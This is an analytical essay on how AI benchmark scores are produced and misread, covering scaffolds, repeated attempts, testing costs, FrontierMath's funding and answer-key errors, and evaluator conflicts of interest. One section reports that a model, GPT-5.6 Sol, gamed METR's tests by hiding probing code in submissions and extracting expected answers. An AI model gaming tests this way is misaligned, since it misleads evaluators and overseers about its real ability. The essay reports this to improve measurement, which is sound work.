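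Agents are more sensitive to their setup. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, changing the scaffold moved scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. Epoch AI found that scaffolds matter most for weaker models, so the choice of scaffold can also change the gap between two models.

Giving a model more tools does not always improve its results. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe an agent that can delegate work to copies of itself, keep notes and search 476,000 mathematics papers offline. In earlier tests on a similar set of conjectures, neither this kind of agent nor access to the papers improved on the results of a basic agent with few tools. Adamczewski and Bloom included both anyway, in case future models could use them better.

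Testers can also let a model think for longer. Many models have a reasoning-effort setting for this, and testers also set a token budget. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that on FrontierMath a model can reason and run Python code for up to a million tokens per problem, but has to submit an answer after 660,000. Much larger budgets are possible. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles in December 2024, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize later estimated that the larger run, with 1,024 samples for each of 100 puzzles, would have cost $456,000 at a related model's prices.

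Fine-tuning, which is further training on tasks like those in the test, can bring out ability that prompting misses. For example, a model may know the mathematics a test requires but rarely have used the tools the test provides. Fine-tuning can also teach the model something new, and testers can't tell from the score alone which has happened. OpenAI trained its o3 preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. ARC Prize had no version without that training to test, so it could not tell how much the training had contributed.

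An outside organisation can fine-tune an open-weight model on its own machines. To fine-tune a closed model, it would have to use a service from the developer and upload its training examples. If those examples closely resembled a private benchmark, uploading them would give the developer material for training models to do well on that benchmark.

### When repeated attempts count

A model that fails a problem once may solve it on another try. If its chance of success is *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

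$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With *p* = 0.2 and *k* = 10, this is 89%, so a model that looks weak in a single attempt can be very likely to succeed at least once in ten.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, so a model's average score on one attempt doesn't determine its score over ten. A model that always solves the same 20 of 100 problems and never solves the others would score 20% however many attempts it gets. If another model has a 20% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, it would also average 20% on one attempt, but about 89% over ten.

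Real models fall in between. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra's predecessor, solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard for Sol, the formula would have predicted 96% within four. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

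Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times to see how much repeated attempts would help, and concluded that another 100 attempts would not reveal many more problems that GPT-5 could solve. It then pooled these attempts with its other runs, including 16 ChatGPT Agent runs that OpenAI carried out and Epoch AI graded. The share of problems solved by at least one model still seemed likely to level off below 70%. Better models have since passed that level. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the benchmark's hardest tier, although the corrections may have made some problems solvable.

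Extra attempts count as capability only if someone can recognise a success without the answer key. Software can check a Lean proof, so a user could run a model ten times and keep a proof that passes. The ten attempts then amount to a single system that costs more to run and has an 89% chance of success. An attacker trying to break into a computer can often tell whether an attempt worked, too.

On a multiple-choice test, getting the right answer in one of several attempts can be pure luck. Someone guessing at random among four options has a 94% chance of picking the right one at least once in ten tries. A user who does not know the answer could take the model's most common response, which helps if its wrong answers are scattered. But if the model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more attempts make that wrong answer more likely to be the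 most common.

A score from repeated attempts also misrepresents how well a model does work that allows only one try, such as sending an important email. A forecaster should therefore publish the number of attempts with the score and explain how it chose among them.

### OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for o3

OpenAI and Epoch AI got very different FrontierMath scores for models named o3. Fortune (2025) reported that o3 scored just over 25% in a demonstration in December 2024, while Epoch AI had found that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored less than 2%. Epoch AI's own result for o3, published on 18 April 2025, was about 10%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) adds that OpenAI's o4-mini scored between 15% and 19% in the same round of tests.

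Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists a more powerful scaffold inside OpenAI and more computing during the test among the possible explanations. Crouse notes that the number of problems in FrontierMath had also changed since December, and that OpenAI had first tested a prerelease version of o3. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the public o3 was a different model from the preview, that it had tuned the public version for chat and other products, and that users could not give it as much computing.

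These explanations have different consequences for a forecaster. If the scaffold or the computing power made the difference, Epoch AI's score understated what o3 could do. If the released model was weaker than the preview, both scores could be right. If OpenAI used an easier selection of problems, the two scores were not comparable. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much each cause contributed to the 15-point gap, because Epoch AI had not taken part in OpenAI's tests.

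The right figure for a forecaster to use depended on what they were forecasting. The 10% was a better guide to what a member of the public could do with o3 in April 2025. The 25% was potentially better evidence of what a leading developer could already do the previous December, with a model and a budget that nobody else had. o3-mini showed a similar gap, which suggests that o3 was not an isolated case.

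### One model, two scaffolds

The effect of a scaffold is easier to see when one organisation runs the same model with and without it. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need.

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports OpenAI's July 2026 investigation into why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on that benchmark. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It could see a record of its moves and some brief notes, but the scaffold deleted the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning between moves and replaced the deletions with compaction,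 which summarises a long history. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in both kinds of scaffold on its semi-private games. The Standard scaffold gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the following scores and costs.

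| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard scaffold | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard scaffold | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

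A tester who tried only the Standard scaffold at low effort would have reported 17.5% for a model capable of 99.9%. More effort did not always help, since Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. Better results did not cost more either. The Provider Adapter was cheaper at every setting, and the cheapest run in the Standard scaffold scored highest.

The Standard scaffold can still be useful for comparing models. Astra's scores in the Provider Adapter are so close to 100% that there is almost no room to measure improvement in its successors, but its best score in the Standard scaffold is 37 points below 100%.

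Mixing the two scaffolds produces a false trend. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a difference of 92 points, although only Sol's score came from the Standard scaffold. With both models in the Standard scaffold, the difference is 55 points, still a very large improvement.

### What more attempts cost

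The twelve runs in the table, all of one model on one benchmark, cost about $359,000 in total. Few forecasting organisations could afford a similar search through settings for every release.

FrontierMath Erdős uses a fixed budget instead. Each model gets one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with a limit of 72 hours and $300 per attempt, so a full run costs up to $20,400. Of the five models Epoch AI tested, Astra solved two problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The four runs that scored zero cost up to $81,600 in total. A model with a 2% chance of solving each problem would still score zero in about a quarter of such runs, so these scores do not prove that the models had no chance.

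Epoch AI gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets or a different agent setup. Astra solved five problems across all attempts, which together cost more than $220,000.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The extra spending produced solutions to three more problems, at over $60,000 per problem, although some of it went on solving problems 74 and 126 again. Every solution to the three problems cost more than $300, so the gain may come from larger budgets as well as repeated attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom do not count these results as a benchmark score because the number of attempts and the budget varied between problems.

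Spending more on the remaining problems did not help. Astra failed all 172 attempts on 56 of them. If each attempt had had a 20% chance of success, we would have expected about 34 successes. It seems more likely that Astra can solve a few of the benchmark's problems fairly reliably and the rest hardly ever.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that by 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems. Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. This shows how quickly a careful and expensive measurement can become out of date as an estimate of what is possible. It doesn't show that Epoch AI missed 12 problems that Astra could have solved, because others may have used different models or none at all.

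### The staff and access that testing requires

In-house testing takes engineering work as well as money for API fees. Epoch AI credits "significant engineering investments" for the detailed logs and more frequent updates on its results hub. Engineers have to build the software environment for each test, connect it to every company's API, and work out whether a failure came from the model or the test setup. Even OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 problems (4.6%) in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of trouble with its infrastructure.

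Choosing the wrong API can lower a model's score. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses API. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference between its own API and the standard format on tau-bench, which simulates conversations with users. OpenAI recommends the Responses API for comparing models, but Epoch AI lists the older Chat Completions API among the settings for its hub. Using the same setup for every model may therefore have lowered the scores of some OpenAI models.

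Open-weight models add another difficulty because many companies host them, and some do it badly. Epoch AI ran several such models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through some hosts and below 40% through others, according to a chart from the study that The Decoder reproduced. Some hosts returned empty or unfinished answers, or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. In another case, the reasoning-effort setting never reached the host, and gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels.

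Other providers refused requests because of rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send in a given time. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. A model that would otherwise score 80% would score 40% if half of its requests were lost this way. Epoch AI normally resolves these errors before it publishes a score on its hub, but this takes time, and the errors are worst for new models.

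Testers can usually avoid hosts that serve a model poorly by using the developer's own API. But Epoch AI warns that developers' APIs often protect data less well than other hosts do, so an organisation with a private benchmark may avoid them. Keeping the items secret can therefore make it harder to get an accurate score.

Rate limits also slow down long tests. If all 68 attempts in FrontierMath Erdős ran to their time limit one after another, testing a single model would take 204 days. Running them all at once would take three days, but the model's developer would have to allow that much use.

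Early access gives testers more time and can show them things customers never see. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards), the model's unedited reasoning, and a guide to setting up Codex, its coding scaffold (METR, 2026). METR had to sign a nondisclosure agreement and let OpenAI review its report.

Testing a model before its release can cause mistakes. When Epoch AI tested Astra, OpenAI had not announced a price, so the software charged each attempt at Sol's price. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, and its failed attempts had used $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the score by excluding a solution to problem 1 that had cost $405. They could not correct the budget display Astra saw during the test, which still showed about $140 left when Astra had spent its full $300 budget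 at the true price. Astra might have worked differently if the display had been accurate. At the true prices, the 65 failed attempts alone would have cost at least $35,000, so Epoch AI's figure of roughly $20,000 for the run probably reflects the intended budget.

Testers also need a rule for refusals. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, and OpenAI switched off the model's usual safeguards before measuring a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. An outside tester with an ordinary account would probably have measured the safeguards more than the ability. On a health test, OpenAI replaced Claude Fable 5.1's refusals with answers from Claude Opus 5, so the score reflects both models. Counting refusals as failures makes sense for forecasts about public products, but forecasting dangerous capabilities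 requires a version of the model that will attempt the task.

The available money is often small compared with these demands. Good Ventures' $70,000 grant for FrontierMath would pay for three full runs of FrontierMath Erdős. An organisation that tested 12 models a year on that benchmark could spend $244,800 on single attempts, excluding staff costs.

### Reading what the model did

Staff also need to read the transcripts, which record what an agent did during each run, because the grader may mark a run as a success when the agent bypassed the task, or as a failure when the software broke down.

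METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in its basic scaffold. In some runs, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another task, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's 50% time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
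|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. At METR's original pace of one doubling every seven months, that gap equals more than two and a half years of progress, and it comes entirely from how the same runs were scored. Under METR's usual rule, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, but an organisation that trusted its automatic graders would have announced a very large improvement.

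METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may put the horizon too low, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the work honestly. Leaving those runs out removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which made the interval so wide. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat. A tester could therefore repair the weak tasks, state the rules more clearly and run the model again, but that takes more time and money.

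### Best performance or a constant setup

An organisation that finds a better setup must decide whether to use it. Epoch AI's study recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to measure the most that AI can do. A forecaster wants to do both, but either approach can distort a trend.

A constant setup understates progress if it holds newer models back more than older ones. Suppose the best models' true scores rise from 40% to 60% to 80% over two years, but newer models depend more on features that an old scaffold lacks. If the scaffold lowers the scores by 10, 20 and 30 points, the measured scores are 30%, 40% and 50%, and progress looks half as fast as it is. ARC-AGI-3's original scaffold may have had this effect, since OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning and the scaffold discarded it.

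Choosing the best setup for each model has the opposite weakness. Scaffolds improve too, so a series that tests a 2024 model in a 2024 scaffold and a 2026 model in a 2026 scaffold includes both kinds of progress. That suits a forecast of when AI will be able to do a certain job, because employers will also use the new scaffold, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know how much the models themselves had improved. Staff may also have spent a month on the setup for one company's model and a day on another's. Epoch AI warns that fitting a scaffold to each model risks tuning the scaffold to the test.

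Models given the same budget in dollars can get different numbers of tokens. A limit of $300 per attempt gives Astra about half as many tokens as Sol, because Astra's tokens cost about twice as much. A dollar limit helps predict when AI will be cheap enough to replace other ways of doing the work. A token limit keeps the amount of text constant, but a token from a larger model may take more computation.

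ARC Prize now plans to publish results for both of its scaffolds and label them clearly. A forecaster could use the constant setup to track the trend and the best setup to estimate the current level. When the old scaffold becomes obsolete, the organisation could run several models in both the old and new scaffolds to connect the two series. A single correction would not be enough, because Astra gained 36 points from the Provider Adapter at maximum effort and 80 at low effort.

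Running everything twice costs more, so a small organisation might use the constant setup for all models and search for the best performance only with the leading ones. Scores for weaker models would then be less reliable, but the forecast depends much less on them.

### Help from people who cannot see the items

An outside team can find a serious fault in a scaffold without the hidden items, as OpenAI did with ARC-AGI-3. Using the public games, ARC Prize's published analysis and the official scaffold, OpenAI found that the scaffold lost the model's reasoning and deleted history. Both faults were general, so they affected the hidden games too. ARC Prize then tested Astra on its semi-private games with OpenAI's two fixes, and the best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%.

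A developer benefits when its own models score highly, so the organisation should run the final test itself and check that the proposed scaffold contains no hints about the tasks. OpenAI says that its two changes were not specific to ARC-AGI-3, and its explanation fits how its products normally work. The organisation could let other developers propose equivalent settings for their own models, because otherwise the company with the most persistent engineers might get the best scores.

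Testers can also get advice before testing begins. OpenAI gave METR a guide to Codex, and such a guide can explain how a model uses its tools without exposing METR's private tasks. The organisation can also draw on techniques developed elsewhere. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes plans to copy methods from recent AI discoveries in mathematics, test them on a collection of unsolved problems, and release the useful code.

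This kind of help works best for faults that appear on every item, such as a low token limit or poor memory. A team that has only FrontierMath's 12 public problems may never see a failure that occurs in one unusual branch of mathematics. The organisation's staff would have to notice it in the private transcripts. They could then write a new public problem that causes the same failure and ask outsiders for a fix.

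## How errors and conflicts of interest come to light

Outsiders can help repair a scaffold without reading a private benchmark's questions, but they cannot tell from a score whether the answer key is wrong or whether a high-scoring company helped fund the benchmark. Both happened with FrontierMath. A contractor's complaint revealed the extent of OpenAI's involvement within eleven weeks of the launch, while Epoch AI took 19 months to correct errors in 42% of the problems.

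### How Epoch AI built FrontierMath

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the benchmark on 8 November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written hundreds of new problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Each answer is a whole number or another mathematical object that a script can check. Reviewers also looked for shortcuts, because Epoch AI wanted a guess made without doing the mathematics to have less than a 1% chance of being right.

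Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for mistakes and ambiguities. Epoch AI then arranged second reviews of a random sample, which found errors in about one problem in 20. Besiroglu and colleagues compared this to the error rate in ImageNet, a set of labelled images, and promised more expert review and larger rewards for people who found mistakes. Only people with access to the private problems could earn those rewards, except for mistakes in the five published samples.

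Epoch AI asked these contributors for much the same secrecy it later required for Tier 4. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, most of them seem to have believed that only Epoch AI would run the benchmark and that companies could see the questions only by searching their API logs.

### What OpenAI paid for and could see

OpenAI announced o3 and its FrontierMath score of about 25% on 20 December 2024. The same day, a fifth version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its support. The first four versions had not mentioned OpenAI, and the new acknowledgement did not explain who owned the problems or who could read them. In January a contractor complained on LessWrong that many contributors had not known about OpenAI's role, and Fortune and others reported the story.

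Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied under the post that Epoch AI had made a mistake. He wrote that its contract had prevented it from revealing the source of the money, or OpenAI's access to the problems, until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder. OpenAI could see a large part of the benchmark but had agreed verbally not to train on it.

Epoch AI then published a fuller account. After the investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, which it owns. Epoch AI may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. Epoch AI had asked for permission to announce OpenAI's involvement before the November launch and received it shortly before the o3 announcement.

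The two accounts differ on what Epoch AI could have told its contributors. Besiroglu wrote that the contract barred it from disclosing the funding source. He also wrote that Epoch AI had told some mathematicians about funding from an AI laboratory, without naming the laboratory. According to the later statement, Epoch AI could have told contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both accounts can be true if the contract protected only OpenAI's name. In that case, the contract would explain why contributors were not told the name, but not why many were not told that an AI company was the sponsor.

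Accounts of the held-out set also differ. Besiroglu said it already let Epoch AI verify OpenAI's results. Elliot Glazer, the project's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit that Epoch AI was still developing it, and the later statement matches his account. Epoch AI therefore had no finished held-out set to check OpenAI's 25% result against when OpenAI announced it.

OpenAI later commissioned harder problems, which became Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes how that set, excluding its two public samples, is divided.

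| Part of FrontierMath | What OpenAI can see | What Epoch AI withholds |
|---|---|---|
| The 300 original problems | All 300 problems and 250 solutions | 50 solutions |
| The 48 private Tier 4 problems | 28 problems with their solutions | 20 problems with their solutions |

The Tier 4 terms protect the held-out problems better, because OpenAI cannot see the questions either.

A held-out set can show whether OpenAI's models do better on the problems it has seen, but these sets are small. For a model that solves about half of the problems, the standard error of the difference between 28 seen and 20 unseen problems is

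$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{28}+\frac{0.25}{20}}\approx 0.146$$

or about 15 points. The model could score 25 points higher on the problems OpenAI has seen, and chance would still be a reasonable explanation. For the original problems the standard error is about eight points, so only a difference of more than about 15 points would stand out.

The held-out problems become more informative when a model solves nearly everything. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, solving 40 of the 41 private problems. Epoch AI had removed seven problems by then, so at least 13 of the 20 held-out problems should have remained, and Astra must have solved at least 12 of them. If OpenAI still could not see those problems, its access to the others explains little of Astra's score.

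### The dispute over OpenAI's access

Besiroglu's assurance that OpenAI would not train on the problems did not satisfy the critics. One asked Epoch AI to get the promise in writing, and another offered to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse. One contributor doubted that a written promise would help much, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it was kept and developers sometimes train on data without noticing. Someone else replied that breaking a written agreement would at least carry a greater legal risk if an employee exposed the breach.

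OpenAI could also benefit from the problems without training on them. A commenter quoted in *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* was content for Epoch AI to test new releases on a private benchmark, but objected to OpenAI being able to run it whenever it liked, because OpenAI could then use FrontierMath scores to choose between versions of a model during development.

Some critics thought that this would speed up the development of dangerous AI and that contributors worried about such AI would have refused to take part. Another commenter guessed that informing the public about AI progress did more good than the faster development did harm.

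For a forecaster, the main problem is that only one company had this access. If OpenAI's researchers used FrontierMath to guide their work, the company's scores would rise faster than its competitors' for reasons unrelated to general mathematical ability. OpenAI staff publicly described the benchmark as "strongly held out", and Besiroglu argued that AI companies themselves benefit from uncontaminated tests. Glazer believed OpenAI's 25% was genuine, but wrote that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own evaluation.

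The wrong answers that Epoch AI later found in its key could help settle the question. A model is so unlikely to match the key by guessing that one giving the same wrong answer has either been trained on the key or made the same mistake as the problem's author. Other companies' models should make those mistakes about as often as OpenAI's, so if OpenAI's older models matched the wrong answers much more often, that would suggest they had been trained on the key.

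### What Epoch AI changed

Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish such agreements without being asked. It now states on its FrontierMath pages that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more and paid work for AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic.

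Epoch AI has also described the terms of some paid evaluations. In July 2025 xAI paid it to test Grok 4 and supplied computing credits. Epoch AI says that it signed no nondisclosure agreement and publishes every result. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4. Technical errors interrupted eight of the 48 problems, and because time was short Epoch AI generally counted those as wrong instead of trying again. One unflattering score does not prove that an evaluator is independent, but a biased evaluator might have delayed or omitted it.

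*Funders* also lists the evaluation of Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, a system of AI agents for research mathematics, as work for the company. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Epoch AI staff entered the problems into the system and collected the answers themselves. The developers did not see the problems or watch the system's work during the test. The system solved 23 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, a record at the time, but it had no token limit, unlike the models Epoch AI normally tests.

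Epoch AI's list of funders gives amounts for nearly all donations but none for paid work, and it may omit contracts worth less than $30,000, so readers cannot work out how much of its income comes from the companies it evaluates. Readers can see that Epoch AI depends heavily on one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, which supplied about $48 million of the roughly $50 million in donations with published amounts. Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, so that it will have more money if AI becomes more important. This gives it a small financial interest in the industry it measures.

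### The errors found in 2026

In January 2026 Epoch AI corrected two Tier 4 problems. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI regraded the models' saved answers and found that five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved it. The other had a faulty question, which made the saved answers useless, so Epoch AI gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it.

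A much larger review followed. On 11 May, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted check had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. It believed most of the flags were valid, and had people review the problems before it changed the scores. It released the corrected benchmark on 12 June.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
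| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 problems, or 42% of the original benchmark. That is about eight times the error rate in its first announcement. If the problems in the 2024 sample were typical and the reviewers counted errors in the same way, they found only about one error in eight. Checking every problem to that standard would have found about 18 errors in the whole benchmark, so a larger sample would have made the estimate more precise but still wrong.

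Reviewers missed so much because following the author's solution can lead them to accept the same false step, and solving a problem independently can take days. AI could not have checked the problems in 2024, when the best models solved less than 2% of them. A forecaster's hardest tests are therefore difficult to check when they are new, which is when the first forecasts based on them appear.

If an AI model checks a benchmark by flagging problems where its own answer differs from the key, it will miss errors where it makes the same mistake as the problem's author. Those errors would stay in the benchmark, and the model would get credit for wrong answers. As with AI grading, the check may also reveal private solutions to the model's developer. *Funders* lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" among Epoch AI's work for OpenAI in 2026, so OpenAI, which owns most of the problems and competes on the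 benchmark, probably paid for at least part of the audit. OpenAI had good reason to want the errors corrected, since they lowered its models' scores, but readers would have more confidence in the result if someone without a model on the leaderboard had checked a sample of the changes.

### How wrong answers delay a forecast

An error in the key usually lowers a model's score, because a correct answer earns nothing. If a share *e* of the items have such errors and the model would solve a share *p* of sound items, its measured score is

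$$(1-e)\,p$$

In Tier 4, 19 of the 50 problems had errors. If the benchmark marked correct answers to all 19 as wrong, a perfect model would have scored 62%. The table shows how this would change the measured trend if true accuracy rose by 20 points a year.

| Years from the start | True accuracy | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 12% |
| 1 | 40% | 25% |
| 2 | 60% | 37% |
| 3 | 80% | 50% |

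Models' true accuracy reaches 50% after 18 months, but their measured score on the benchmark takes three years to get there. A forecaster who extends the measured trend in a straight line would expect 90% a little more than six years after the start, when true accuracy reaches it in three and a half. But the measured score would stop at 62%, and the forecaster might mistake that limit for a slowdown, as on SWE-bench Verified.

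Something like this may have affected Epoch AI's own forecast that the share of FrontierMath problems solved by at least one model would level off below 70%. Errors affected 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3. If none of those had been solvable, the highest possible score would have been 57%. Some must have been solvable, because a small ambiguity doesn't always change the answer. But the apparent limit may have come partly from errors in the benchmark.

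Benchmark errors affect forecasts of proportional growth less than forecasts of when a score will pass a particular level. If a model's true accuracy doubles, its measured score also doubles, because the errors reduce the earlier and later scores by the same fraction.

The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Tier 4 reportedly rose from 35% to 73% after the corrections, which removed seven flawed private problems and fixed 12 others. Those percentages correspond to 17 of 48 problems solved before and 30 of 41 after. Removing the seven problems would have raised the score only to 41%. Even if GPT-5.5 had then solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have had 29 correct answers, so at least one gain must have had another cause, such as luck or different settings. The corrections still probably account for most of the 38-point rise. A forecaster who combined the old and new scores in one series would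 mistake that rise for a large improvement in the model, which had not changed.

The rankings can mislead in the same way about Google's co-mathematician, which scored 48% on the old problems, compared with GPT-5.5's 73% on the new ones. Only 29 to 31 of the old private problems were free of errors, so if the co-mathematician's 23 correct answers were all on those, it solved at least 74% of them.

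Errors that block every model equally don't change the models' ranking. Even small corrections can change close rankings, though, because only some models will solve a repaired problem. After the January corrections, GPT-5.2 Pro received credit for both repaired problems and GPT-5 Pro for one, with each problem worth about two percentage points.

### How long public tests stay wrong

Publishing a benchmark lets outsiders check it for errors but doesn't ensure that anyone will. EVMbench is a public benchmark on the security of blockchain programs. Within weeks of its release, OpenZeppelin, a company that audits such programs, publicly reported faults in it. The company already had the expertise to check the benchmark, and finding mistakes in a well-known benchmark is good publicity for an auditor.

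SWE-bench Verified is also public and had far more users, yet about 18 months passed between its release and the audit that led OpenAI to abandon it. OpenAI had created that version, so the main review still came from the maker. FrontierMath's errors took 19 months to come to light. These are only three cases, but they suggest that publishing a benchmark does not by itself get it checked sooner. Both late audits came in 2026, when the makers had much stronger AI models to help them.

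One of the ten public problems in FrontierMath's February 2025 set contained an error that Epoch AI did not fix until January 2026. Until then, the grader had marked several models wrong for correctly answering the question as written. The logs for these ten problems are open, so an outsider could have noticed that different models gave the same answer and that it differed from the answer key.

An organisation can run the same check on private items with little extra work, because it already has the models' answers from its normal tests. When several strong models give the same "wrong" answer, staff should review the answer key. The method is less useful when a benchmark is new and models rarely agree, and it misses errors that the models share with the item's author.

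Publishing a benchmark makes it easier to prove an error once someone has found it. OpenZeppelin could point to particular faults and let readers judge them. Epoch AI can say how many private problems it corrected, but outsiders can't check whether the originals were wrong or the new versions are right.

### Evaluators who sell training data

OpenAI was linked to FrontierMath because it paid for the test. A different conflict arises when an evaluator sells training data to the companies it ranks. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) uses Scale AI as its main example, because it runs the SEAL leaderboards and lists OpenAI and Cohere among its customers.

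Such a company might design tests that suit its clients' models. It might also favour these models unintentionally, by using similar questions in its training data and its tests, or by having the same people write training answers and judge test answers. Those people would tend to prefer models that had learned their style.

Bansal and Maini simulated the last of these with AI models in place of people. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answer 10,000 instructions, and used each set of answers to fine-tune a copy of the same small Mistral model. The two copies responded to 805 new requests, and GPT-4o and Claude each chose between each pair of responses.

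| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (51%) | 396 (49%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39%) | 489 (61%) |

Each judge scored its own student model higher than the other judge did. Switching judges changed each student model's score by about 44 points on Chatbot Arena's rating scale, while companies advertise leads of 5 to 20 points.

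The experiment does not show which judge was biased, because it had no independent judge to compare them with. Bansal and Maini calculate a self-bias of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude and suggest that the two may judge differently. But both figures come from the same gap of 93 votes, divided by 721 for GPT-4o and by 885 for Claude. That gap could have arisen if only one of the models favoured its own style, or if both did.

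It is also uncertain how far the result applies to people, because a language model has a more uniform style than a large group of human experts, and earlier research found that models recognise and favour their own writing. Bansal and Maini note that they do not see the effect in SEAL's actual rankings. The paper discloses that Maini works at DatologyAI, which curates training data, so he too has a commercial interest in the field.

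The risk of bias is greatest when people judge the quality of a response. Writing style doesn't affect a script that checks a number on FrontierMath. The risk is higher in Epoch AI's tests on its own work, because its staff decide whether a chart or report is good enough. They could reduce it by hiding which model produced each piece of work and by keeping people who have written training data for a tested company off the panel.

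A list of contracts doesn't show every connection. Besiroglu left Epoch AI to co-lead Mechanize, a start-up that builds benchmarks and training data for AI developers, and he still advises Epoch AI. His biography on Epoch AI's website discloses both roles. Readers would learn more if Epoch AI also stated there whether he can see private items.

### What a small organisation can afford

Bansal and Maini propose that evaluators publicly disclose their financial interests and keep their training-data and testing businesses apart, as banks put barriers between departments with conflicting interests. Disclosure is easy unless a sponsor wants secrecy, in which case the organisation must be willing to lose the contract. Epoch AI would have avoided much of the dispute if its agreement with OpenAI had allowed it to announce the funding and the access from the start.

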